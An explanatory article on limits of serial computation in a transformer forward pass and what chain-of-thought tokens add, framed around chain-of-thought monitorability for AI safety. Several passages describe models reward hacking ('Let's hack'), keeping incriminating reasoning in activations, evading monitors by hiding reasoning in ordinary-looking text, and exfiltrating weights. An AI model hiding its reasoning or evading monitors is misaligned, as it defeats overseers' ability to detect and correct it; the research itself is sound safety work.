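# Must a language model write down its hard reasoning? The limits of serial computation in a transformer forward pass

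## Why would a language model have to think out loud?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads a prompt, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Tokens are pieces of text such as short words, parts of longer words, digits and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often around 100,000. Nearly all leading models are based on the transformer, a design introduced in 2017.

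Many models write intermediate tokens before answering a hard question, noting partial results or trying an approach and abandoning it. This text is called the chain of thought, or trace. A prompt can elicit it, and developers of "reasoning models" also train for it, mostly by rewarding the model when its final answer is right.

The trace helps the model with hard questions and gives people something to inspect. A monitor, often a second language model, can read an AI agent's trace and flag problems such as a plan to sabotage the task. A clean trace is less reassuring if the model could have made such a plan silently. Some researchers argue that a model can't do sufficiently hard reasoning silently because of how information moves through a transformer.

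### Inside one forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from its input tokens to the next output token. It starts by turning each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, then revises these vectors in a series of layers. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 36 layers, and OLMo-3-32B has 64. The vectors that the layers produce are called the model's activations.

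Each layer has two parts, which Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, describe compactly. Attention comes first, and it is the only place where positions in the text exchange information. The vector at position $j$ yields a query $q_j$, and every position $i$ up to and including $j$ yields a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The better a key matches the query, the more its value counts in the result:

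$$\text{out}_j = \sum_{i \le j} w_{ji}\, v_i, \qquad w_{ji} = \frac{e^{q_j \cdot k_i}}{\sum_{m \le j} e^{q_j \cdot k_m}}$$

The restriction $i \le j$ is the causal mask, which lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions. A layer runs many such attention heads in parallel, then applies a feedforward network to each position separately.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary item and converts the scores into probabilities. It then samples one token, which becomes the next input, and another forward pass begins.

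Earlier positions never attend to later ones, so their activations stay the same when a new token arrives. The software therefore keeps the keys and values of all earlier positions in a cache, and each new pass computes only the newest position. This cache becomes very large in a long conversation, and it seems like an obvious place for a model to carry on a long train of thought without writing anything down.

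### Up and across, but not down

It cannot serve that purpose, at least not for a chain of steps longer than the network is tall. Write $h_i^\ell$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, with $h_i^0$ for the token's own vector at the bottom and $L$ for the number of layers. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, list the two channels through which information moves between positions:

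$$\text{attention:}\quad h_i^{\ell} \to h_j^{\ell+1} \quad (i \le j)$$

$$\text{token feedback:}\quad h_i^{L} \to p_i \to x_{i+1} \to h_{i+1}^{0}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability distribution over next tokens and $x_{i+1}$ is the token drawn from it. Attention moves information to later positions and up one layer at the same time. Only the sampled token carries information from the top layer back to the bottom. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, while the vector at the top layer holds thousands of numbers.

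Suppose that layer 10 worked something out at position 5. Layer 11 can read the result at position 6 or just as easily at position 900. Layer 3 can't read it at either position, even though the result is already in memory. Layer $\ell$ reads only what layer $\ell-1$ produced, at the same position or earlier ones, and layer $\ell-1$ reads only what layer $\ell-2$ produced. Any chain of results that ends at layer $\ell$ therefore runs through at most $\ell$ layers, however many positions it spans. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls the cached activations "depth-frozen" for this reason.

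A computation's serial depth is the length of its longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. A longer prompt gives a transformer far more to compute in parallel but hardly adds serial depth. It adds a little if one counts elementary operations instead of layers, because attention sums over all $T$ positions. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts each such sum as $\log_2 T$ serial operations, so doubling the text adds one more operation per sum.

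When a model writes out its reasoning, each sampled token goes back in at the first layer and starts another pass through all $L$ layers. Generating $T$ tokens therefore allows a chain of up to $T \times L$ layers. This works only if the token depends on the earlier result. If the model would have written the same token whatever it had computed, the token gives the first layer no information about that result.

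In a standard transformer, no layer needs a higher layer's output from an earlier position. The restriction exists so that the hardware can process all positions at once during training, when the whole text is already known. During generation, tokens come one at a time anyway, so the restriction has no benefit, as Wang and colleagues point out. They and others have built variants that send hidden vectors back to the bottom of the network. The argument is different for those variants, and what follows concerns only the standard design. There, anything sent back to the bottom must pass through what *T^2MLR* (2026) calls an "unembed–decode–embed bottleneck".

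The restriction shows up in experiments. Fan and colleagues trained small models to execute programs of 100 random statements, such as "increase x" or "if x is 4, increase y", without writing down intermediate values. Each update leaves a variable's current value one layer higher, so after a few updates no layers remain. With three variables, a standard transformer reached 33.7% accuracy, and doubling its layers from four to eight raised accuracy to only 47.4%. A variant whose layers could all read high-level results from earlier positions reached 99.1%. Pretrained language models can also run out of layers on questions that take two lookups, such as the birthplace of a film's director. Tirosh and colleagues cite 2024 work by Biran and colleagues on cases where the model finds the first answer with too few layers left for the second lookup. Copying the late result back into an earlier layer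 fixed up to 66% of those failures.

### Following a list of pointers

*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) uses short programs like "K = apple, B = K, D = B" as a test. Finding the value of D means following a chain of pointers from D to B to K, which is set to apple.

A model that can write out its steps can follow one pointer per token. It looks up D and writes B. In the next forward pass it looks up B and writes K, and in the third it looks up K and writes "apple". Each pass does only one lookup, so the same shallow network can follow a chain of any length if it writes one token per step. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves that this procedure works in an abstract model of a transformer in which attention fetches a single earlier token per pass.

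A model that must answer at once has to do all the lookups in one pass through its layers. The simplest way is to do one per layer. A low layer gets from D to B, the layer above gets from B to K, and the next finds "apple". The small models in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) learned to do this when trained on questions of the form "who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?". Interfering with a model's representation of the first intermediate person mattered most in the first layer, with the second person in the second and third layers, and so on up the layers. A model that does one lookup per layer can't follow a chain that needs more lookups than it has layers. Tomlinson and colleagues also prove a version of this limit. In their abstract model, $\ell$ layers that each fetch at most $b$ tokens cannot reliably follow chains of $2\ell b + 3$ or more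 pointers if the list is long enough.

A transformer can do better than one lookup per layer, because all positions compute at the same time and every line of the program can follow its own pointer at once. After one round, the line for D holds what B points to. In the next round it can read from a line that has also jumped ahead, so the distance covered doubles each time. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove for a closely related lookup task that a number of layers proportional to $\log k$ is enough for $k$ hops, and that efficient transformers cannot do it with fewer. A thousand hops then take on the order of ten rounds. This is consistent with the result of Tomlinson and colleagues, because attention in their model fetches the original tokens and a short summary of the text, so a line cannot pass on what it has already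 looked up.

Pretrained models fall well short of both schemes without extra training. Jin and colleagues gave thirteen of them pointer chains and asked for the answer directly. The longest chain a model could follow with 80% accuracy was between 1.4 and 3.6 lines, with a median of 2.2 (the fractions come from interpolation). The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 4.0. Jin and colleagues then trained an add-on at a single layer of Qwen3-8B, under 0.01% of the model's size, without changing the original weights. Accuracy on 24-line chains rose from 15.5% to 99%, and a version trained for longer could follow 50 lines in one forward pass, which is more lines than the model has layers. Attention in the middle layers had begun to reach several lines up the chain at a time.

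A model's default performance when it answers immediately is weak evidence of what it could do after a small change to its weights. The number of steps a person would take is also a poor guide to the serial depth a problem requires. Pointer chains make the routes easy to see, but they have a parallel shortcut. To argue that a model must write down some of its reasoning, we need problems without such a shortcut. Complexity theory offers candidates because it classifies problems partly by how well they split into parallel work.

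Current models can follow very long chains in ordinary use. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) found that claude-sonnet-5 followed about 300 links and that gpt-5.6-terra still succeeded at 320, the longest chain they tried. They describe the chain of thought as external memory for "any running value that can be named and found again". These models are stronger and the test is different, so the gap from Jin and colleagues' figures does not measure the effect of writing alone. Writing also does not help with every task. Dai and Fan asked models to count long rows of identical items, where a note made halfway cannot be tied to the item it refers to. Across 77 models run with reasoning on and off, the median gain from reasoning was zero.

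### Necessity, propensity and the four premises

The best-known statement of the safety argument is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It gives two separate reasons why a trace might reveal what a model is doing. The first, necessity, is that on some tasks the model cannot succeed unless it writes its reasoning down. The second, propensity, is that models tend to think out loud even when they could succeed without it.

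Models' propensity to write down their reasoning has proved useful in practice, since monitors have caught misbehaving models that wrote things like "Let's hack" in their traces. But this propensity might fade if training penalizes long traces or if a model learns that someone is reading them. A trace the model did not need may also contribute nothing to its answer. In one of Dai and Fan's counting tests, a model stopped its written tally at 93 and said it would settle on 198, which was correct. Necessity would be a more reliable basis for monitoring, because a model that hid its reasoning could no longer do the task. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the monitoring success so far comes from propensity and how much from necessity.

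Spelled out, the argument from necessity to a readable trace has four premises:

1. A forward pass has bounded serial depth.
2. Only tokens carry results from the upper layers back to the first layer.
3. Some reasoning, strategic planning included, needs more serial steps than one forward pass offers.
4. People can read, in the tokens, the reasoning that passes through them.

The limits on depth and feedback follow from the architecture of a standard transformer. They are about as well established as anything in this field, though knowing that a bound exists doesn't establish how large it is in a real model.

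The premise about planning is much less settled. Brown-Cohen and colleagues support it with a classical result on Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions over time under uncertainty. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit can solve the general planning problem for these processes. But this result is about the hardest cases as problems grow, and a workable plan to deceive a supervisor might be far easier to find. Korbak and colleagues call it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think many of them probably do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model copying its own weights out of a company's servers.

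Together, these three premises support the claim that reasoning that needs more serial steps than a forward pass offers must pass through written tokens. We can call this the necessity claim. The stronger visibility claim is that people can also read and understand such reasoning in those tokens, which requires the premise about readability as well. Korbak and colleagues combine the two claims in what they name the "externalized reasoning property", but they qualify the second. They write that hard tasks force a transformer to use its trace as working memory, but that humans can understand the trace only "by default".

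Even if the necessity claim is right, it guarantees little text. A model with 30 layers that follows one pointer per layer would need three forward passes to follow a chain of 90 pointers. It would have to write one token after the 30th pointer and another after the 60th, and the third pass would produce the answer. The other 87 lookups would not appear in the text, so a reader would have to guess them. Models today usually write far more than this, but the architecture doesn't require it. Korbak and colleagues also allow that, even on a hard task, the written reasoning may contain only benign-looking steps while the incriminating ones stay in the activations.

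The reason to expect readable reasoning traces is that models first learn to predict text that people wrote. This gives them a strong habit of using words as people do, which researchers call a natural language prior. Later training on hard problems rewards any trace that leads to a correct answer, readable or not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that this later training has so far shaped traces less than the original training did, but that this may change if developers scale it up.

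Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of operations that passes through no interpretable step. In a standard transformer, such a chain can go up through the layers or across to later positions, but it can return to a lower layer only by passing through a token. The calculation assumes that tokens are interpretable. If they are not, the opaque chain runs through the whole reasoning trace. The researchers propose to check this assumption by testing whether a reader of the trace can answer questions about what the model did, and by trying to make models evade a monitor. Models have so far struggled to evade monitors on tasks where they need the trace, but the researchers expect that training a model specifically to hide its reasoning in ordinary-looking text would eventually succeed.

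## What can a transformer not compute in one forward pass?

A pretrained model that fails to answer a question immediately may only lack the right training, as Jin and colleagues showed for pointer chains with a small add-on. A firm limit has to hold for every setting of the weights. A transformer's expressivity is what it could compute with some setting of its weights, whether or not training finds that setting. Most of what researchers know about it comes from comparing transformers with Boolean circuits.

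### Circuits and the classes they define

A Boolean circuit passes a string of bits through a loop-free network of gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its fan-in is the largest number of inputs to any gate. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth is the circuit's version of serial depth.

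A single circuit handles inputs of only one length. A transformer accepts texts of many lengths, so the comparison needs a family of circuits, one for each input length $n$, and looks at how their size and depth grow with $n$. The family must also be uniform, which means that some simple program can print the circuit for any given $n$. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) shows the problem with non-uniform families. If we number all computer programs, a string of $n$ ones can stand for the question of whether program $n$ halts. No algorithm can answer this question for every $n$, but a non-uniform family can, because there is only one such string per length and each circuit can have the right answer built in.

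Five classes of problems matter here, and each contains the one above it. "Polynomial" means at most $n^c$ for some fixed $c$.

| Class | What it allows | A problem it contains |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant depth, polynomial size, AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | adding two numbers |
| TC0 | the same, plus majority gates | multiplying two numbers |
| NC1 | depth proportional to $\log n$, polynomial size, gates with at most two inputs | evaluating a logical formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) |
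| L (logarithmic space) | a program with working memory proportional to $\log n$ bits, enough for a few pointers into the input | deciding whether a path joins two points in a network |
| P | a program with polynomial running time | working out the output of any given circuit |

Even AC0 contains problems that look serial, such as adding two long numbers. People carry digits from right to left, one column at a time, but a circuit can work out all the carries at once. In binary, a carry reaches a column if some column further right produces one and every column in between passes it on. A separate AND gate can check each possible starting column, and an OR gate combines the results.

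Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute the majority of $n$ bits, so TC0 is strictly larger than AC0. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), as of August 2026 nobody had proved even that TC0 is smaller than P.

### A forward pass as a shallow circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can recognize only languages in TC0 if its number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the text and its internal values have $O(\log n)$ bits of precision. A language here is a set of strings, and recognizing it means correctly deciding whether any given string is in the set. Choosing the next token from a fixed vocabulary is a similar task with more than two possible answers, so the result also applies to an ordinary forward pass. It does not apply to a model that can read its own earlier output.

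Writing down a position in a text of $n$ tokens takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, or 20 bits for a million tokens. Logarithmic precision therefore lets a vector point to a few places in the text but not store a copy of the whole text. Real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, however long the text is, which in theory is an even tighter restriction.

The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit and connects these circuits, most of which are lookup tables. A function of $c \log_2 n$ bits has only $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$ possible inputs, so a circuit can use one AND gate for each input. For each output bit, an OR gate joins the AND gates of all the inputs for which that bit should be 1. With NOT gates at the bottom, this gives a circuit of depth 3 and polynomial size. This construction works for any function of that many bits, so the theorem covers any feedforward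 network that meets the precision limit and can run in similarly little memory.

The circuit for the whole transformer has these stages:

1. A lookup table turns each token and its position into a vector. This takes depth 3.
2. For every pair of positions, a lookup table computes how well the key matches the query. All pairs work in parallel, at depth 3.
3. For each position, a circuit of depth $d_\oplus$ adds up the $n$ match scores, so that the attention weights can sum to one.
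4. A lookup table multiplies each vector by its weight, again at depth 3.
5. A second circuit of depth $d_\oplus$ adds up the $n$ weighted vectors.
6. A lookup table combines the attention heads and applies the feedforward network, at depth 3.

Every layer repeats stages 2 to 6. With $d$ layers, the total is

$$\text{depth} = 3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d.$$

This formula does not depend on the text length $n$, because $d_\oplus$ is a constant. For Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the depth is $327 + 72\,d_\oplus$ whether the prompt has 100 tokens or 100,000.

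The two sums are the only stages that need majority gates. They take $n$ numbers as input, so a lookup table for them would have exponentially many rows, and no constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute them at polynomial size. If a head attends equally to $n$ positions that each hold a 0 or a 1, it computes the fraction of ones, and comparing that fraction with one half gives the majority. Adding constant inputs to a majority gate turns it into a gate that tests whether at least $k$ of $n$ bits are 1. A row of such gates, one for each $k$, gives the exact count in a single step, and somewhat larger circuits of constant depth add up numbers with many bits. With two-input gates, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use to measure depth, the same sum takes a depth of about $\log n$.

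If precision stays constant as the text grows, the class shrinks to AC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta credit this result to Li and colleagues, among others. The rough reason is that a head's attention weights add up to one, and a fixed number of bits can only represent fractions down to some smallest value. If that value is one thousandth, much smaller weights round to zero, and at most a thousand positions can have any weight. The head can then only count up to a fixed bound, which doesn't require majority gates. For example, a circuit can test whether at least three of $n$ bits are 1 by taking the AND of every group of three and the OR of the results, which needs about $n^3/6$ gates.

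The theorem that transformers stay within TC0 also holds when precision grows as any polynomial in $n$, as Chiang (2024) proves in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*. This removes most of the worry that the limit is an artifact of rounding, which earlier proofs that transformers can simulate any computer had avoided by assuming infinitely precise numbers. Lookup tables would be far too large at polynomial precision, so Chiang builds circuits for the arithmetic itself and approximates the exponential function in attention by the first terms of its Taylor series. The result also covers transformers with exact real numbers, as long as the gap between their outputs for "yes" and "no" does not shrink faster than $2^{-\text{poly}(n)}$. Chiang notes that nobody could compute with such precision in practice.

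Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the parallelism that makes transformers practical to train. They suggest that any equally parallel architecture will have a similar limit, and call this the parallelism tradeoff.

### What shallow circuits can do

TC0 contains sorting, multiplication and division, all of which take a person many steps on paper. To sort a list, a circuit compares every pair of items at once and counts, for each item, how many others are smaller. That count is the item's place in the sorted list. To multiply two binary numbers, a circuit produces all the shifted copies of one number at once and adds them up with majority gates. Division is much harder to do in constant depth. Computer scientists didn't prove that uniform TC0 circuits can do it until around 2000, and Chiang's proof relies on that result.

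*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) cites experiments in which transformers struggled with multi-digit multiplication, and more so as the number of steps grew. The TC0 bound does not explain these failures, because TC0 contains multiplication. Training may not have found the right weights, or the models may have had too few layers for the multiplication circuit, which can be deep even though its depth does not grow with the length of the numbers.

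The upper bound is also close to what transformers can compute. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers with a simplified form of attention, which averages over the highest-scoring positions, recognize every language in uniform TC0 if the input includes enough blank tokens.

Running a model many times in parallel and taking a majority vote over the answers also stays within TC0, because the vote adds only one more majority gate. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the task of finding which of two points in a network is connected to a given third point, when exactly one of them is. It proves that, if TC0 does not contain all of L, a majority vote over polynomially many short attempts, each with a fixed number of written tokens, does hardly better than a coin flip as the network grows.

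### Shuffling five objects

The standard example of a problem that seems to lie just outside TC0 is finding where each of five objects in a row ends up after a long list of instructions for rearranging them is carried out.

Suppose the objects are ABCDE and there are two kinds of instruction. "Swap" exchanges the first two objects, and "shift" moves the first object to the end. The list swap, shift, swap, shift changes the row from ABCDE to BACDE, then to ACDEB, CADEB and finally ADEBC. Someone who works through the list this way only has to remember the current row, which has just 120 possible arrangements, but they need one step per instruction.

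It is faster to combine the instructions before applying them. A swap followed by a shift always leaves the first object in place and moves the second to the end, so we can combine the two without knowing the row's current order. Applying the combined instruction twice turns ABCDE into ACDEB and then into ADEBC, as before. For a longer list, we can combine neighboring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,000 instructions takes ten rounds and a list of a million takes 20. Each round needs only a small circuit, so the problem is in NC1. The same doubling lets a transformer follow $k$ pointers in about $\log k$ layers.

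The depth still grows slowly with the length of the list, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Some kinds of rearrangement allow a better shortcut. If every instruction only shifts the row, the order of the instructions doesn't matter, so a circuit can count the shifts and take the remainder after dividing by five. TC0 circuits can do both. A fixed number of counting rounds is also enough for arbitrary rearrangements of four objects, but nobody has found a method of this kind for five.

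Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-object problem is NC1-complete, meaning that it is in NC1 and very simple circuits can translate every other problem in NC1 into it. The translation builds an AND gate out of two rearrangements, $x$ and $y$, each of which may be switched on or off. It performs $x$, then $y$, then undoes $x$, then undoes $y$. If either rearrangement is off, the other's two steps cancel and the row ends up as it began. The row can change only if both are on, because then the order matters.

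With five objects, we can choose $x$ and $y$ so that the result is a rearrangement of the same type as $x$ and $y$. We can then use it as an input to the next AND gate, and repeat this to any depth. A NOT gate takes only one extra rearrangement. With four objects, everything cancels after three levels of nesting. Each level of the circuit makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth $c \log_2 n$ becomes a list of at most $4^{c \log_2 n} = n^{2c}$ instructions, which is polynomial in $n$.

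Suppose a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision could solve the five-object problem for lists of every length. The problem would then be in TC0, and so would everything else in NC1, making the two classes equal. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer exists. The same argument applies to evaluating logical formulas, another NC1-complete problem. Chiang points out that transformers can check whether a formula's brackets match, but cannot determine whether the formula is true unless TC0 and NC1 are equal.

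This problem suits the necessity claim well because it is trivial for anyone who can write down the current row after each instruction. It also resembles tasks that models do in ordinary use. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a basic form of state tracking, which a model also needs to follow a chess game or the execution of a program.

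### An unproved conjecture

Most complexity theorists think that TC0 and NC1 differ, but nobody seems to have proved it yet. A proof would also show that TC0 differs from P, which Kolaitis and Sengupta described as an open question in August 2026. AI has since solved many old problems in the field. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of AI-generated proofs as of October 7, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, but none of them separates TC0 from NC1.

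In November, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. OpenAI also proved that multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes at least $n^{2.25}/2$ multiplications or divisions. Both results concern arithmetic circuits, in which each gate adds or multiplies whole numbers or other algebraic quantities. For Boolean circuits, the matching bound on matrix multiplication was still unproved on November 29, according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). Any statement about what is open may soon be out of date, given the pace of these results.

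If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, the depth limit would remain, but the five-object problem would no longer be beyond it. The example would have to be a harder problem, which would need a weaker assumption. Computing the output of an arbitrary circuit, for instance, is P-complete, so it is outside TC0 as long as TC0 and P differ. Merrill and Sabharwal also propose using transformers to probe the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. If a transformer trained on an NC1-complete problem generalized perfectly to harder instances, that would be some evidence that the problem is in TC0.

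### Limits without a conjecture

At least one problem, computing the permanent of a matrix, is provably impossible in one forward pass. The permanent is a sum like the determinant, but without the minus signs. As Merrill and Sabharwal note, Allender proved in 1999 that TC0 circuits satisfying a strict uniformity condition cannot compute it. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed, in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), that transformers with logarithmic precision satisfy that condition too. Together these results prove the impossibility without relying on a conjecture. But they do little to support the necessity claim, which needs problems that a transformer can solve easily with written steps but can't solve in one forward pass. The permanent is so hard that a polynomial number of written steps probably wouldn't be enough either.

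The oldest limits of this kind come from *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019). Hahn studied transformers with hard attention, in which each head attends only to the highest-scoring position. He proved that they cannot determine, for all input lengths, whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones (the parity problem) or whether a string's brackets match. Parity can be solved by reading the string from left to right and remembering a single bit. The proof assumes nothing about precision or the computation between attention layers.

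The proof fixes some input bits so that the attention heads ignore most of the others. Suppose a head always attends to the earliest position containing a 1. If we set the first bit to 1, the head will attend to it whatever the other bits are. Heads can follow more complicated rules, but Hahn shows that fixing a small fraction of the input is always enough to make the first layer ignore most of the rest. The same method then works for each later layer. After the last layer, the output depends on at most $c$ of the bits that remain free, where $c$ does not grow with the input length $n$. Changing any other free bit changes the parity but not the transformer's answer, so the answer must sometimes be wrong.

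Actual language models use soft attention, which spreads weight over many positions, and Hahn has only a weaker result for them. Changing one symbol in an input of length $n$ changes the final activations by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$, so the model's confidence on parity falls as strings get longer, though its answers can still be correct. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a soft-attention transformer that recognizes parity with perfect accuracy, and they used layer normalization, a standard rescaling step, to make its confidence arbitrarily high. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) describes a version with three layers. These constructions are consistent with the circuit results, since parity only requires counting, which TC0 circuits can do. The hard-attention result shows how much the details of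 attention matter, but it isn't evidence that a real model must write anything down to compute parity.

Hahn also explains why it is hard to prove more. A proof that soft-attention transformers cannot evaluate logical formulas with perfect accuracy would separate a version of TC0 from NC1, which is the conjecture one would like to avoid assuming.

Chen and colleagues got around this obstacle by using the causal mask. They consider prompts that contain $L$ lookup tables, followed by a starting value and a query. The model must look up the starting value in the last table, combine the result with part of the query to find an entry in the table before that, and continue in this way back to the first table. The model needs the earliest tables last, and these are by far the longest. While the network processes them, the mask blocks any information about which entry will matter, and there are too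 many entries to pass them all on.

Chen and colleagues prove that a transformer needs more than $L$ layers to handle $L$ tables unless it is very wide, and that $L+1$ layers are enough even for a narrow one. Without the mask, a transformer can do the task with a number of layers proportional to $\log L$, again by doubling. A single layer is also enough if the transformer writes down each intermediate result.

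For the proof, Chen and colleagues imagine a team in which each member holds one part of the prompt. Each layer corresponds to one round of messages, and information can only flow from earlier parts of the prompt to later ones. The width of the network limits how many bits a message can contain. Between rounds, the members may compute anything, however difficult. Chen and colleagues show that after each round, many versions of the tables not yet used would have led to the same messages. After $L$ rounds, some of these versions require different answers, but the member who has to answer can't tell them apart. Because the proof relies only on limits to how much information moves, it doesn't depend on any conjecture about circuits.

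Of the two unconditional results, this one is closer to real language models. It allows soft attention, and the mask is a standard feature of today's models rather than a simplification. Its weak point is the condition on width. If $H$ is the number of attention heads, $d$ the dimension of each head and $p$ the number of bits per value, the theorem applies only when

$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}}.$$

The exponent shrinks quickly as layers are added, from $1/16$ for one layer to $1/256$ for two. With two layers and a product $Hdp$ of 1,000, the prompt would need at least $1{,}000^{256} = 10^{768}$ tokens before the theorem ruled anything out.

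## How much computing power do intermediate tokens add?

A transformer that takes its own output as input is not bound by the limits of a single forward pass, because each token it writes starts another pass at the first layer. What it can compute then depends on how many tokens it writes. Theorists express this number as a function $t(n)$ of the input length $n$, much as they do a program's running time.

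Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, bounded this power from both sides. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t)$ be the problems that some transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens. Let $\mathsf{TIME}(t)$ and $\mathsf{SPACE}(t)$ be the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve with about $t(n)$ steps or $t(n)$ cells of memory. Then

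$$\mathsf{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t), \qquad \mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t + \log n), \qquad \mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2),$$

where the tilde means that logarithmic factors don't count.

The two upper limits are easy to prove. A Turing machine can run the transformer in quadratic time because it has to compare each of the $n+t$ positions with at most $n+t$ others. For the memory limit, the machine only has to store the tokens written so far and recompute each forward pass from scratch, which takes logarithmic memory because everything in TC0 is also in L. The first inclusion is harder to prove and requires constructing a transformer that imitates a Turing machine.

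For particular lengths of the chain of thought, the results are as follows.

| Tokens written | What a transformer can solve | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| a fixed multiple of $\log n$ | nothing outside TC0 | fixed vocabulary, logarithmic precision |
| proportional to $n$ | all regular languages, including the five-object problem | logarithmic precision, averaging hard attention, modified normalization |
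| proportional to $n^2$ | also whether a directed path joins two points in a network | the same, and no position attends to itself |
| polynomial in $n$ | exactly the problems in P | the same as for $n^2$ |
| unlimited | anything a computer can solve | several versions, some with soft attention |

Averaging hard attention spreads a head's attention weight equally over the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest. The modified normalization lets a layer select part of a vector before rescaling it. Both are idealizations that the positive results need, but the upper limits on what $t$ tokens can do hold without them.

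### Why a few tokens hardly help

A model with $V$ tokens in its vocabulary that writes $c \log_2 n$ of them can produce only $V^{c \log_2 n} = n^{c \log_2 V}$ different chains of thought. This number is polynomial in $n$, so a circuit can test all the chains at once. For each chain, it runs the forward pass at every position in parallel and checks that the model would write the chain's next token. If the model always picks its highest-scoring token, exactly one chain passes every check, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. The checks add only a constant number of layers of gates, so the computation stays in TC0.

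This argument comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They also prove that a transformer with constant-bit precision stays inside AC0 if it writes only a logarithmic number of tokens, so it can't even compute parity on long inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved only that a transformer with a logarithmic chain stays within L, and they knew of no reasoning problem that such a chain would help with.

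So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the five-object problem at every length by writing a fixed multiple of $\log n$ tokens. This is a formal version of the necessity claim, but it concerns growth rates. For a text of a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ chains of 20 tokens. A circuit that tried them all would be impossible to build, even though its size grows only polynomially with $n$.

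### Writing down a state for every symbol

A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input once from left to right and is always in one of a fixed number of states. A table gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. The languages these machines recognize are called regular. The five-object problem is regular because a finite automaton can solve it with one state for each of the 120 arrangements.

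Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can imitate any finite automaton by writing $n+1$ tokens. Each token records the automaton's state after one more input symbol. For the five objects, each token is the current row, such as BACDE. To produce the next token, the transformer needs the latest state, which is the token it has just written, and the next unread instruction, which it locates from the number of states it has already written. A feedforward network then looks up the new state in the table.

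A transformer with a wide enough forward pass can write one state per block of instructions instead of writing every state. It uses a lookup table to combine the instructions in each block, which holds about $\log n$ of the $n$ instructions in the list. For a list of a million instructions, a block would contain between a few and a few dozen, depending on the width.

### How tokens can stand in for a Turing machine's memory

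A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head positioned over one cell. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head and looks up what to do in a fixed table. It then writes a symbol in the cell, moves the head one cell left or right, and possibly changes its internal state. This simple machine can run any computer program.

To simulate one, a transformer writes one token per machine step, recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction in which the head moved. There are only finitely many combinations of these, so a fixed vocabulary is enough. The tape can become far too long to fit into a vector, and the transformer never stores it. It reconstructs the one cell it needs from the history of changes, in a few layers:

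1. It adds up all past head moves to find where the head is now.
2. It searches for the most recent step at which the head was over the same cell.
3. It reads off the symbol that the machine wrote at that step. If the head has never been there, the cell still holds its original content.
4. It looks up the state and symbol in the machine's table and writes the next token.

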